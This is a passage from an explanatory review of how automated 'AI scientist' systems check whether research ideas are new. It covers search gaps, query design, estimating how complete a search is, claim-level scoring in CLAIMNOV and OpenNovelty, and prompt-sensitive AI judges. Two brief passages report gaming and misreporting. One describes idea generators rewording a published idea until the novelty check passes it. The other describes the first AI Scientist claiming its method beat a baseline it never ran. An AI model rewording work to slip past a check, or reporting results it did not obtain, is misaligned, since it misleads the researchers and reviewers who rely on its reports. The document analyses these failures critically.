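Novelty checks can also miss the newest papers, because a database can't return a paper until it has indexed it. The first AI Scientist's check searches only Semantic Scholar, so it misses preprints that are on arXiv but not yet in that index. AutoResearchClaw also queries arXiv directly, which should shorten the delay. Fixed collections, which affect ResearchAgent's critic and AI-Researcher's reference list, are worse because they don't update at all. The AI Co-Scientist's first review relies on the model's memory, which stops at its training cutoff. CoI-Agent's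 code has a built-in date limit and a list of papers to exclude. Both are useful in controlled experiments, but anyone who reuses the code for real research should check their settings.

The second AI Scientist sorts matches by citations, which can hide new work even when the index contains it. The effect depends on whether the system sorts the matches before or after cutting the list to ten. If it sorts first, the wind preprint, with perhaps four citations, would be cut in favor of well-known papers on birdsong. If it first keeps the ten most relevant matches, the preprint stays but comes last in the list, where a model may give it less weight. The survey's description fits either order, so an auditor would need to check the code.

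The number of results per query matters too. In Section 1's example, a broad query returns the whale article in sixth place. The first AI Scientist, with ten results per query, would retrieve it. CoI-Agent, which stops at five, would miss it, as would Agent Laboratory's literature review. More rounds help only if the new queries are different enough. Ten variations on "wind noise birdsong" may return much the same ten papers each time.

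Most of these checks read only titles and abstracts, so retrieving more papers or ranking them better would not reveal a step that a paper describes only in its methods section. In the first AI Scientist, the idea being checked is also short on detail, because it describes its experiment in only two to four sentences. Whether the check matches the idea to a paper therefore depends heavily on which details the two texts happen to mention.

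### Ideas that change after the check

Even a perfect search covers only the idea as it was when the search ran. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that the second AI Scientist saves its idea to a file after the literature search and never changes it. Experimental results feed a tree of further experiments but don't change the idea. Yamada and colleagues explain that a model writes a plan and code for each new experiment, and that the system tends to build on the branches that perform best. The method can therefore drift from the idea the search covered.

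Suppose QuietStart's subtraction step brings only a small gain. In one branch, the system mixes the wind it has measured into other training recordings, and this works better. The system develops that branch and writes it up as QuietStart. The finished method now closely resembles the June 2025 preprint, which the original search was not aimed at finding. Changes like this may even tend to bring a method closer to existing work, since other researchers are likely to have already found an approach that works well. The search for citations during writing could still find the preprint, but only after the experiments are over.

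AutoResearchClaw can change its hypothesis openly. If its approach proves fundamentally flawed, the system returns to hypothesis generation and records the failure as new evidence. In the algorithm that Liu, Qiu and colleagues give, however, the system collects literature only once, before this loop. The keyword check is part of the hypothesis stage and may run again, but it is only advisory. At the end, the system checks every reference against four databases to confirm that it exists, and a model assesses its relevance. These checks catch invented references but cannot reveal a paper that is missing from the list.

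Ideas also change in response to the check. When CoI-Agent rejects an idea, it generates another and checks again, with no limit on attempts. SciMON, another system in Liu and colleagues' survey, rewrites an idea until its similarity to earlier ones falls below a threshold. This can lead to a better idea, because the model learns which paper to move away from. But it can also produce the same idea, reworded so that the check no longer matches it to the earlier paper. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, warn that an AI judge may give contradictory ratings to identical ideas in different words.

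Repeated attempts make this worse. If a check wrongly passes one in ten ideas that are already published, and a generator keeps proposing such ideas, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 10% after one attempt to 34% after four (1 − 0.9⁴) and approaches 100% as attempts continue, assuming the attempts are independent. A system that regenerates rejected ideas should therefore keep the rejected versions and the papers they matched, so that someone can see whether the accepted idea differs in substance or only in wording.

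### The 2025 evaluation of the first AI Scientist

The best-known independent evidence on how a built-in novelty check performs comes from Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the first version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o (the May 2024 release) on ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, in this case films. They supplied a code template and two starting ideas. The system generated ten more ideas, and its novelty check classified all 12 as new.

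One of these was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure that adjusts a model after each small sample of data. Micro-batching, a well-established technique, divides the data into very small groups. The experiment failed to run, so the mistake never reached a finished paper. Beel and colleagues also list as already known hybrid matrix factorization, which combines methods for predicting ratings, and both of their own starting ideas. They acknowledge that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems. Even so, being the first to apply a known method to film recommendations is a much smaller claim than inventing a new method.

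The novelty check passed a starting idea called e-fold cross-validation as new, although papers using exactly this name were available on Semantic Scholar. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation divides the data into *k* parts and tests a model on each part in turn, after training it on the others. The e-fold variant chooses the number of parts as it goes, to save computing time and energy. The finished paper didn't cite the earlier e-fold papers, and the system didn't rerun k-fold, the obvious baseline. The paper still claimed that e-fold performed better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can save energy but by design cannot outperform k-fold.

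Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword matching. That could explain several of the wrong verdicts, but it doesn't explain this one well, because a search for the idea's name should have found the papers. Only the search log would show whether the model never searched for the name or saw the papers and dismissed them. The seven finished papers' other citations were also weak, with a median of five references per paper and only five of the 34 references dating from 2020 or later.

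The evaluation covers one dataset, one template and one research area, so 12 out of 12 is not a general error rate. In earlier trials, the check did occasionally flag an idea as not new.

The models have changed most since then. When Liu and colleagues gave the same check a 2026 model and made the source paper available to it, it rejected every disguised copy, but it also rejected many new ideas. A stronger model may have made a lenient check too strict, at least when the search finds the relevant paper.

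Some systems have also improved their searches. The checker in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) gathers a wide set of papers and has a model re-rank them before it compares the idea with the best matches. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a search tool that covers arXiv, DBLP, OpenAlex, OpenReview, Semantic Scholar and Crossref. Its Scoop-Check then compares an idea with earlier papers separately on problem, mechanism, key insight and field of application. The whale article would match QuietStart on mechanism but not on field, which is much more useful to know than a single "not similar". Zhao and colleagues tested the whole suite by having AI judges rate the ideas it produced, so their results don't show how many relevant papers the search finds.

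These improvements have not reached every system. AutoResearchClaw, published in May 2026, still counts shared keywords.

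## Searching for the closest prior work

The built-in checks mostly search for an idea in the words the model used to write it down. A more thorough search starts by taking the idea apart. A person or an agent can follow these eight steps:

1. Split the idea into its problem, mechanism, data and finding. Close prior work may share only one or two of these, and a query that describes the whole idea favors papers that resemble it in every respect.
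2. Write short queries for each part in the vocabulary of several fields. Another field may have solved the same problem under a different name.
3. Search at least two databases, with the newest papers first. Recent work is the most likely to outperform the new method, and a list sorted by citations puts it last.
4. Search for benchmarks, datasets and rival methods by name. Researchers make up names for their own methods, but they use the standard names for everything they test on or compare with.
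5. Go through the works that the nearest papers cite, and the later works that cite them. Citations lead to related papers whatever words those papers use.
6. Read the full text of the top candidates, since an abstract may leave out the part that matters.
7. Record every query with its date, database and sort order. Otherwise nobody can repeat or check the search.
8. Search again shortly before submission. Other groups will have published in the meantime, and the method may have changed.

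### The steps applied to one idea

The data-cleaning paper that left out ShapleyPipe is a useful example because we know which paper is missing. Suppose a researcher starts from roughly the same idea, that the repair steps in a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The problem is choosing and ordering steps for a messy table. The mechanism is to run many combinations and work out how much each step contributes. The data are tables with missing values and other errors, from which a classifier makes predictions. The expected finding is that whether a step helps or hurts can depend on its position.

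*ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the same problem but calls it data preparation. The table lists eight queries for the idea and the words in each that appear in neither ShapleyPipe's title nor its abstract (counting "order" and "orders" as one word).

| Part | Vocabulary from | Query | Words missing from ShapleyPipe's title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Databases | data cleaning operator interaction | cleaning, interaction |
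| Problem | Automated machine learning | automated data preparation pipeline | none |
| Problem | Applied machine learning | preprocessing order classification accuracy | preprocessing |
| Mechanism | Game theory | Shapley value pipeline steps | steps |
| Mechanism | Experimental statistics | factorial design interaction preprocessing | all four |
| Mechanism | Compilers | phase ordering pass contribution | phase, ordering, pass |
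| Data | Rival methods | Learn2Clean TPOT tabular | all three |
| Finding | Applied machine learning | scaling before imputation lowers accuracy | before, lowers |

The first query uses the words of the agent's own title. It matches ShapleyPipe only on "data" and "operator", which are too common in this literature to help much. Replacing "cleaning" with "preparation" makes a large difference. The statistics query shares no words with ShapleyPipe, but it might find older experiments with the same finding. Compiler researchers call the problem of arranging optimization steps "phase ordering", and their ways of dividing the credit may apply here too.

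This comparison covers only wording. ShapleyPipe's rank in search results would also depend on the other papers in the database, and it is easier to write good queries for a paper one already knows. The ShapleyPipe wording and references used here come from a revision dated November 20, 2026, so the agent may have had access to a different version.

Good evidence supports keeping queries short. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna 540 questions, each describing one computer science paper through obscure details. When they told the model to paste the whole question into the search, the right paper appeared in the results for 38% of the questions. With short keyword queries that the model could revise, this rose to 88%. Both figures are inflated, because the results could include up to 200 papers and half of the full-text collection was papers that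 the benchmark asks for. With keywords, the right paper was in the top 20 for 62% of the questions. Splitting each question into sub-questions found the right paper no more often than keywords did. That may not hold in a search for prior work, where the parts of an idea often lead to different papers, because every clue in these questions pointed to the same paper.

Specific wording matters too. The tool in *Idea2Prior* (2026), which searches for earlier papers that match a research idea, found nine of ten target papers from detailed descriptions, five of ten from descriptions with some details removed, and two of ten from short, vague ones. The last two sets share target papers, so the drop from five to two probably comes from the wording. On those two sets, Gemini's Deep Research mode fell from three to one, while ChatGPT's stayed at three. Ten queries per level are too few to rank the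 tools.

A simple way to vary the wording is to write each query at three levels of technical detail. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Pro to write three such queries for each of 70 papers: one in accessible terms, one using the discipline's concepts and methods, and one combining distinctive technical details. For the mechanism in the example, these might be "which cleaning step helps most", "contribution of preprocessing operators" and "Shapley value position-dependent operator".

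ShapleyPipe first appeared in October 2025, seven months before Zhang and colleagues' study, so a newest-first search on the topic should list it near the top. Sorting by citations would instead favor the few papers that are highly cited.

A second database helps when the first doesn't contain the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 tool for checking the novelty of mathematical results that found nothing when the earlier source was outside its collections.

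### From the first results to the nearest papers

Citations are another way to find ShapleyPipe. Someone working on data cleaning is likely to come across Learn2Clean, an earlier tool that learns which cleaning steps to apply. ShapleyPipe cites Learn2Clean, so it should appear in a list of papers citing that tool if the citation index has processed the preprint. ShapleyPipe's references include CtxPipe and HAIPipe, which are more recent than Learn2Clean and could serve as baselines. A full-text search for "Avila", one of the test datasets, is another way to find ShapleyPipe.

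Following citations forward works best from a paper that is a few years old and widely cited in the area, while following them backward works best from the newest paper, which already cites much of the recent literature. Neither direction helps when two fields don't cite each other. Birdsong researchers, for example, may never have cited the whale article.

ShapleyPipe presents a method for building pipelines in its abstract, but its introduction also reports an experiment on the order of the steps that the abstract leaves out. Chang and colleagues applied the same three steps to a clinical dataset in two different orders. Accuracy was 74.3% when the pipeline rescaled the data after creating new features, and 71.7% when it rescaled first. A researcher planning to report that order matters needs to know about this result.

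Agents often don't read the relevant papers their searches find. When Li and Zhao's model used keyword queries, the right paper appeared in its results for 476 questions. For 277 of these, the model gave a wrong answer without ever trying to look inside that paper. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the model never tried to look inside it in 83 of 175 cases.

Li and Zhao then added a rule that made the model look inside an unread candidate before searching again or answering. The model made 27% more attempts to look inside candidates, but the number of questions for which it reached the right paper rose only from 191 to 199, and its accuracy stayed at 24.6%. Reading more papers therefore helps little without a good way to choose them. One option is to read the two or three best matches for each part of the idea, so that papers on the same topic don't take up all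 the reading time.

The searcher should also look for negative results. Zhang and colleagues warned their agents that someone might already have tried an idea and found that it didn't work. The searcher can look for such results with a query like "preprocessing order no effect".

For QuietStart, an entry in the search log might read: "February 3, 2026; Semantic Scholar, by relevance; query 'noise subtraction animal calls'; read 50 titles, opened 4 papers; whale article shares the mechanism." Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that calling a result new only means that nobody found it in the literature they could reach at the time. The log shows what that literature was. They also count a search only if the agent retrieved and read the source, so the log should distinguish papers someone opened from papers that only appeared in a list.

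Before submission, the searcher can rerun the logged queries for papers published since the last search, and add queries for any part of the method that has changed. The nearest papers are also worth reopening, because revisions can add results or comparisons. Chang and colleagues' latest revision came more than a year after their first version.

### How the Idea Novelty Checker automates the search

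Shahid, Radensky and colleagues automated several of these steps in the Idea Novelty Checker, the system described in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. It collects papers by up to three routes:

- A language model writes keywords and possible titles for papers on the idea, and the system searches Semantic Scholar for them.
- The system submits the whole idea to Semantic Scholar's snippet search, which compares it with passages of about 500 words from inside papers.
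- If the user supplies papers that inspired the idea, Semantic Scholar recommends similar ones.

The system then uses embeddings to select the 100 collected papers with the highest cosine similarity to the idea. A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) re-ranks these by application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match the idea on all four come first, followed by those that match on domain and purpose, and then those that share a purpose, mechanism or evaluation. Finally, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the top ten and decides whether the idea is new.

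Shahid and colleagues tested what each component adds by removing it, using 58 ideas that were already known. The last column shows the average number of the full system's ten papers that each version also selected.

| Version | Ideas correctly labelled "not novel" | Papers shared with the full system's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52 of 58 (90%) | 10 |
| Re-ranking by general relevance | 8 of 58 (14%) | 8.0 |
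| Embedding filter, no re-ranking | 6 of 58 (10%) | 7.9 |
| Snippet search only | 5 of 58 (9%) | 2.9 |
| Keyword search only | 3 of 58 (5%) | 1.2 |

In the second row, ranking by general relevance changes only about two of the ten papers, yet the number of correct verdicts falls from 52 to 8. The checker's definition of novelty may explain this. An idea counts as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one respect, so a "not novel" verdict can depend on a single paper that matches it in every respect. The full system's re-ranking puts such papers first. Still, this is a very large effect for two papers, and someone should repeat the test on other ideas before relying on the result.

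The test also can't show how often the checker raises a false alarm. A program that answered "not novel" every time would have scored 100%.

The ranking order can push out relevant baselines. The whale article matches QuietStart on mechanism but not on application domain, so every paper about recognising birds in noisy recordings would rank above it, and it could easily miss the top ten. Separate shortlists for problem and mechanism would avoid this. Relevant papers might also be lost at the verdict stage. Snippet search can find a step that is mentioned only in a methods section, but the model that gives the verdict is given only the abstract, so it might dismiss a paper that the search was right to find.

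### How much search agents find

A search agent chooses its own queries and decides which papers to open, instead of following a fixed pipeline. *AstaBench* (2025) is a set of tests for research agents from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's announcement, the institute's own Paper Finder, an agent built for finding papers, significantly outperforms general-purpose agents at that task.

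The most discouraging result for general-purpose models, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, comes from *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where models found under a tenth of the hard targets. The benchmark's search environment contains more than three million arXiv papers. In 600 of its 1,000 questions, the agent has to identify a single paper from its details or recognise that no such paper exists. In the other 400, it has to find every paper that fits a description, nine on average.

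Xiong and colleagues tested 13 models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash, Seed 2.0 Pro, Qwen3-Max, three sizes of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the single-paper questions, answering 9.4% correctly. "Under a tenth" applies only to these models in a common setup. OpenAI's Deep Research product answered 11 of 50 randomly sampled questions correctly (22%). The strongest of the 13 models have since been replaced. In Li and Zhao's study, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 24.6% on the answerable questions from the same set, although their enriched collection made the task easier.

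These questions are also much harder than an ordinary search for prior work. The question writers avoided main claims and dataset names, and reworded the clues so that keywords wouldn't match. One question asks for a paper in which three components account for about a third of the variance in some learned vectors, by someone who had earlier posted a preprint on predicting sequences of points. A researcher checking an idea can at least name the topic. But the researcher doesn't know whether the paper exists, and only 60 of the benchmark's questions ask for a paper that doesn't exist.

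On the questions that ask for a whole set of papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 9.3%. The score is intersection over union, which is the number of correct papers the agent lists divided by the number of distinct papers in its list and the correct set combined. An agent that lists 50 papers, including five of the nine correct ones, scores 5/54, or 9.3%, even though its recall is 56%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent listed too many papers, which matters less in a search for prior work than missing the important one.

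Three other tests come closer to what a researcher needs. *TaxoBench* (2026) measures how many expert-cited papers an agent can find. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a research problem with the solution removed and asks for earlier work that would help solve it. *ScholarStack* (2026) includes a test that runs 50 queries from LitSearch, an older benchmark, on a fixed collection of 64,183 papers.

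| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *TaxoBench* | Recall of papers cited by experts | 21% for the best agent (o3); at most 25% for three newer agents |
| Ding and colleagues | Quality of the top ten, from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant papers near the top | 0.284 for the best agent |
| *ScholarStack* | Recall in the top ten | 79% for a full-text baseline |

The newer agents in TaxoBench improved their recall mainly by listing more papers. Ding and colleagues also found that agents were better at finding one useful earlier paper than at assembling a broader set. This is a problem because a comparison table may need several earlier papers.

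The 79% probably reflects the test more than the search method. *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval* (2026) warns that short, keyword-like queries and fixed collections can make a search system look better than it is. *SAGE* (2026) adds that models may have been trained on the papers in older test sets. The lower figures are a safer guide for an idea that overlaps with a preprint from last month.

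Searching more widely is fairly cheap. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 cost $1.14 to $1.39 per query and took a median of about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Running such an agent on all eight queries in the example would cost around $10. That is a small expense for most research projects, but it is about as much as Zhang and colleagues spent on a complete paper, which may help explain why automated systems search so little.

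### When to stop

An agent that stops searching hasn't necessarily found everything. On questions that ask for a set of papers, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 3.7 turns, which Xiong and colleagues consider premature. More turns don't guarantee a better result. Claude Opus 4.6 took 27 turns and scored lower because it kept papers that didn't fit the description.

The overlap between two searches gives a better indication. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant papers, a second finds 16, and 12 are in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 20 papers, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the relevant papers, there must be about 16/0.6 of them in total:

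estimated total = (first search × second search) / found by both = 20 × 16 / 12 ≈ 27

Together, the two searches found 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 of an estimated 20 × 16 / 12 ≈ 27 papers, so about three are still missing. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The searcher has to decide what counts as relevant before counting, for example any paper that shares at least two of the idea's four parts. The estimate is also rough when the numbers are small. If only ten papers had appeared in both searches, the estimated total would be 32, and if 14 had, it would be 23.

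The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real searches rarely are, because both tend to find well-known papers with standard vocabulary and miss obscure ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If there are 15 more relevant papers whose vocabulary appears in neither search, they don't change any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate stays at 27 when the true total is about 42. At the extreme, a second search that repeats the first finds the same 20 papers, and the formula gives 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, as if nothing were missing.

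Running the same agent twice comes close to this. AutoResearchBench's website, *High-Difficulty Academic Research Benchmark*, reports results for up to 16 runs per question. When the task was to find a single paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right one in 8% of cases with one run, and in 21% of cases at least one of 16 runs found it. When the task was to find a set of papers, its best score rose only from 6% to 13%, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that repeated runs tend to miss similar sets of papers. The evidence is indirect because they took the best run for each question and did not combine the lists.

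Different agents can also miss the same papers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), three agents all failed to find any correct paper for the same 20 of 1,111 queries, although each went through hundreds of candidates per query.

The two searches should therefore differ as much as possible. One could use keywords in Semantic Scholar, while the other starts from a few known papers and follows citations in OpenAlex. Ideally, a different person or a model from another developer runs the second search without seeing the results of the first. But both searches have to cover the whole idea. If one covers only the problem and the other only the mechanism, they will have few papers in common and the estimate will be far too high.

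The usual error makes a search look more complete than it is, so a low share of papers found is a strong reason to continue, while a high share is only a weak reason to stop. A sensible rule is to stop once the searches have found at least 95% of the estimated total and the latest search has added nothing to the five closest papers. These thresholds are judgment calls, and a major claim deserves stricter ones.

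In the example, the first two searches found 24 of about 27 papers, or 90%, so the search continues. Suppose a third search, by a new route, finds 18 relevant papers, 17 of them already among the 24. Treating the first two searches as one gives an estimated total of 24 × 18 / 17, or about 25.4. The three searches together have found 25 of these, or 98%. If the new paper is only loosely related to the idea, the searcher can stop. If it is one of the five closest, the searcher should follow its references and citations before counting again.

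## Deciding whether an earlier paper anticipates the idea

Suppose the search for QuietStart has found both the whale article and the wind preprint. A person or a model still has to decide whether either paper anticipates the idea, meaning that the paper already contains it. The whale article has QuietStart's method but nothing to do with birds or wind, so whether it anticipates the idea depends on what "the idea" covers.

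### One verdict on the idea, or one on each claim

Most built-in checks give one verdict on the whole idea. That suits a system that has to either run an idea or drop it. It also allows for borrowing, which is part of almost all research, since a paper that combines an old method with a new finding can still be worth writing.

A single verdict discards useful information. Most of the checks that Liu and colleagues tested name an earlier paper only when they reject an idea. If such a check passes the idea because QuietStart concerns birds and the earlier article concerns whales, the record won't include that article, although it should be one of the baselines. A rejection can be just as unhelpful if it doesn't list the matching claims, because nobody can tell whether the check found real prior work or only a paper on the same topic.

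Judging each claim separately would show that the whale article covers QuietStart's method and that no paper on the list applies it to birdsong. The researcher could then keep the idea, narrow the novelty claim and add the whale method to the comparison.

Rejecting a proposal as soon as one earlier paper seems to establish its central claim is far too strict. When Liu and colleagues tried this rule, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 56.8%.

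People also disagree about individual claims. Liu and colleagues gave two trained annotators 100 ICLR reviews in which a model had detected a dispute over prior work. The annotators agreed in 81 cases on whether the reviewer was disputing the paper's novelty, and in 73 on whether the model had identified the right earlier paper. They agreed on the kind of dispute (such as a duplicate, a substantial overlap or a small improvement) in only 52 cases, so Liu and colleagues dropped that question.

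### How CLAIMNOV combines the claims

CLAIMNOV, the check that Liu and colleagues built, collects evidence claim by claim and then gives a single verdict. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads the idea's title and description and lists one to four contributions. It labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. It also notes what the claim is about and what it asserts. QuietStart's method claim is about where the noise estimate comes from, and asserts that it comes from the half second before the song. The model does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference pool.
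2. **Retrieve matching claims.** For each claim, the software uses embeddings to find the nearest earlier claims of the same type, at most one per paper. It normally takes ten, and up to 40 if the pool is large.
3. **Rate the coverage.** GPT-4o mini rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one. A 1 means that the two are unrelated, and a 2 that they share only a topic. A 3 means partial coverage with important differences, a 4 strong coverage with minor differences, and a 5 that the earlier claim covers everything of substance.
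4. **Combine the ratings.** The software calculates a coverage score for each claim and a novelty score for the whole idea.
5. **Pass the profile to a judge.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims with their matches and ratings, and decides whether the idea is new.

The calculation in the fourth step first converts each rating to a number *e* between 0 and 1:

e = (rating − 1) / 4

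It then sorts the matches from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5 e₂ + 0.25 e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

claim novelty = 1 − coverage

Suppose QuietStart makes two claims and each has three matches. For the method claim, the whale article gets a 5 and two other papers get a 3 and a 2, which convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The numerator is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.3125 and the denominator is 1.75, so the coverage is 0.75 and the claim novelty is 0.25.

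The other claim, a result, is that the method improves bird recognition in windy recordings. The wind preprint gets a 4 because it reports the same kind of improvement with a different method. Two other papers get a 2 and a 1. The coverage is (0.75 + 0.125 + 0) / 1.75 = 0.5.

To combine the claims, the software gives each type a weight *w*: 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.

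idea novelty = 1 − (w₁ × coverage₁ + w₂ × coverage₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For QuietStart, this is 1 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 − 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.4. (When CLAIMNOV scores a full paper instead of a proposal, each claim also counts in proportion to the number of passages that support it.)

The score depends heavily on the weights. An old method for an entirely new problem scores 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67, while an entirely new method for an old problem scores 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.33. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as an assumption about AI research that other fields would have to adjust. Even within AI, a researcher whose main contribution is a method may disagree with these weights.

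One paper is enough to disprove a novelty claim, but because this score averages the ratings, one paper isn't enough to bring it near zero. If one of ten matches gets a 5 and the other nine get a 1, the coverage is only about 0.5. Anyone who reuses the formula should therefore look at the highest rating as well as the average.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows both effects. They had a model rewrite a reinforcement learning paper, *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization*, as a proposal that looked unrelated. CLAIMNOV extracted four claims from the proposal and gave the original paper a 4 on three of them. The fourth, a "problem" claim about testing the method on language models and robots, had one weak match and the largest weight. Although the proposal was a copy, its novelty score was 0.52. Without the fourth claim, the score would have been about 0.39.

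The score doesn't decide the verdict, and the judge's prompt doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues looked for a threshold score that would separate new ideas from old ones but found no good one. In one test, the score ranked a claim that a reviewer had praised as new above the same paper's other claims 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judge sees the profile itself, with up to five rated matches for each claim, and the abstracts of up to eight of the papers. It decides whether any one paper already tackles the idea's central problem in essentially the same way. If one does, the judge names it, lists the claims it covers and gives a reason in a sentence or two. In the reinforcement learning example, the judge rejected the proposal and named the original paper. With that paper removed from the pool, it let the proposal pass.

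Another published example is closer to the whale problem. A paper on designing molecules together with the steps for making them was an ICLR 2022 spotlight, but a reviewer traced part of its method to an earlier paper, *Barking up the right tree*. CLAIMNOV gave the earlier paper a 3 on the method claim, and the judge passed the proposal because no single paper combined all its contributions. The earlier paper stayed in the profile, where a researcher could find it and use it as a baseline.

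The judge could pass or fail QuietStart. The whale article addresses a different problem, which favors a pass. But under the judge's prompt, an idea also isn't new if an earlier paper anticipates a core contribution, and the subtraction is QuietStart's core contribution. Either way, the 5 next to the whale article is more useful to the researcher than the verdict.

The profile can only include claims that the first step extracts. Liu and colleagues examined 160 ICLR submissions in which a reviewer had traced a contribution to an earlier paper. CLAIMNOV extracted at least one claim of the disputed type in all 42 disputes about methods, but in only 19 of 37 about problems and 12 of 39 about resources. A person should compare the extracted claims with the idea before relying on the later steps.

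### Checking contributions against full papers

CLAIMNOV takes the claims of earlier papers only from their abstracts. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested ResearchArena) describes a system that compares full texts. The system is meant to help peer reviewers, so it starts from a finished paper.

A model first extracts the paper's core task and one to three claimed contributions. After a search, it compares the paper with up to ten candidate earlier papers per contribution, one at a time. For each contribution, it decides that the candidate can refute the claim to novelty, that it cannot, or that the relationship is unclear.

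A "can refute" verdict requires a word-for-word quote from each paper, one stating the contribution and the other showing the earlier work. The software looks for both quotes in the two texts, allowing for small differences. If it can't find them, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute". This keeps invented quotes from being used as evidence, but it only confirms that the words are there, so someone still has to read both passages and decide whether they describe the same thing.

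"Cannot refute" is a much weaker result than it sounds, because it covers candidates that have little in common with the paper, those that partly overlap with it, and those for which the model failed to supply a genuine quote. Zhang, Tan and colleagues accept this because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors than a missed overlap. Researchers checking their own idea should have the opposite priority, since looking at one more paper unnecessarily takes a few minutes, but missing a relevant one can invalidate their results. They should therefore read the explanations attached to the "cannot refute" verdicts too. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also warn that this verdict doesn't establish novelty, because the search may have missed the relevant paper.

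OpenNovelty doesn't analyse tables, figures or pseudocode, and it handles formulas poorly. It could find the whale article's subtraction step in the methods section but could not read the wind preprint's 88% from a results table. Its creators have published reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions, but in January 2026 they still listed a comparison with expert judgments as future work, so the system's error rate is unknown.

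### How far to trust an AI judge

In both systems, a language model makes the decisive comparison. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such judgments are, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges. All six models now have successors.

The researchers used reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions to find ideas of known novelty. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the passages in which reviewers called a contribution new or not new, and a PhD student who checked 50 of them agreed with its reading of 47. A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel submissions had to meet the reverse of each condition. This produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less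 novel ones, each written as an abstract without its results.

Sternlicht and colleagues also paired the 154 novel ideas with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in a single pass from only the research area. No reviewer had seen the generated ideas, so the researchers assumed they were less novel than the human ones.

A computer science professor then judged 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. In 25 of them, the strongest judge, Opus 4.6, had not chosen the human idea. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good support for the labels, because the labels were most likely to be wrong on these pairs. But it is one person's opinion, and an experienced reader may recognise generated text by its style.

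Sternlicht and colleagues showed the judges the same pairs with different prompts. If a judge gives two different answers about one pair, at least one must be wrong, so the main result doesn't depend on the labels. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the human idea over the generated one.

| Prompt | Human idea chosen |
|---|---|
| Asks which idea is more novel, with detailed criteria and warnings against trivial combinations | 77.9% |
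| States that conference reviewers found one idea novel and the other not, and asks which | 93.5% |
| Asks which of the two ideas is novel, without mentioning the reviewers' verdict | 40.9% |

GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%) between the last two prompts, though some of these changes were to or from a tie. It was the extreme case, and the more successful prompt may have helped it by mentioning reviewers, which could hint at which idea was a real submission. Style alone doesn't explain the difference, though. When the researchers rewrote all the ideas as short research plans, GPT-5.4 chose the human idea only 22% of the time with the last prompt.

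Results with one model or one kind of idea also didn't reliably predict results with another. On pairs of human ideas, the same prompt change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. GPT-5.4 seemed steadier on these pairs, but not on single human ideas, where removing the warnings against trivial combinations raised its score by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 7.

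An AI judge may not reliably show that one idea generator is more original than another, because the result can depend on the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker Claude model. The stronger model won 38% of the comparisons with one prompt and 67% with another.

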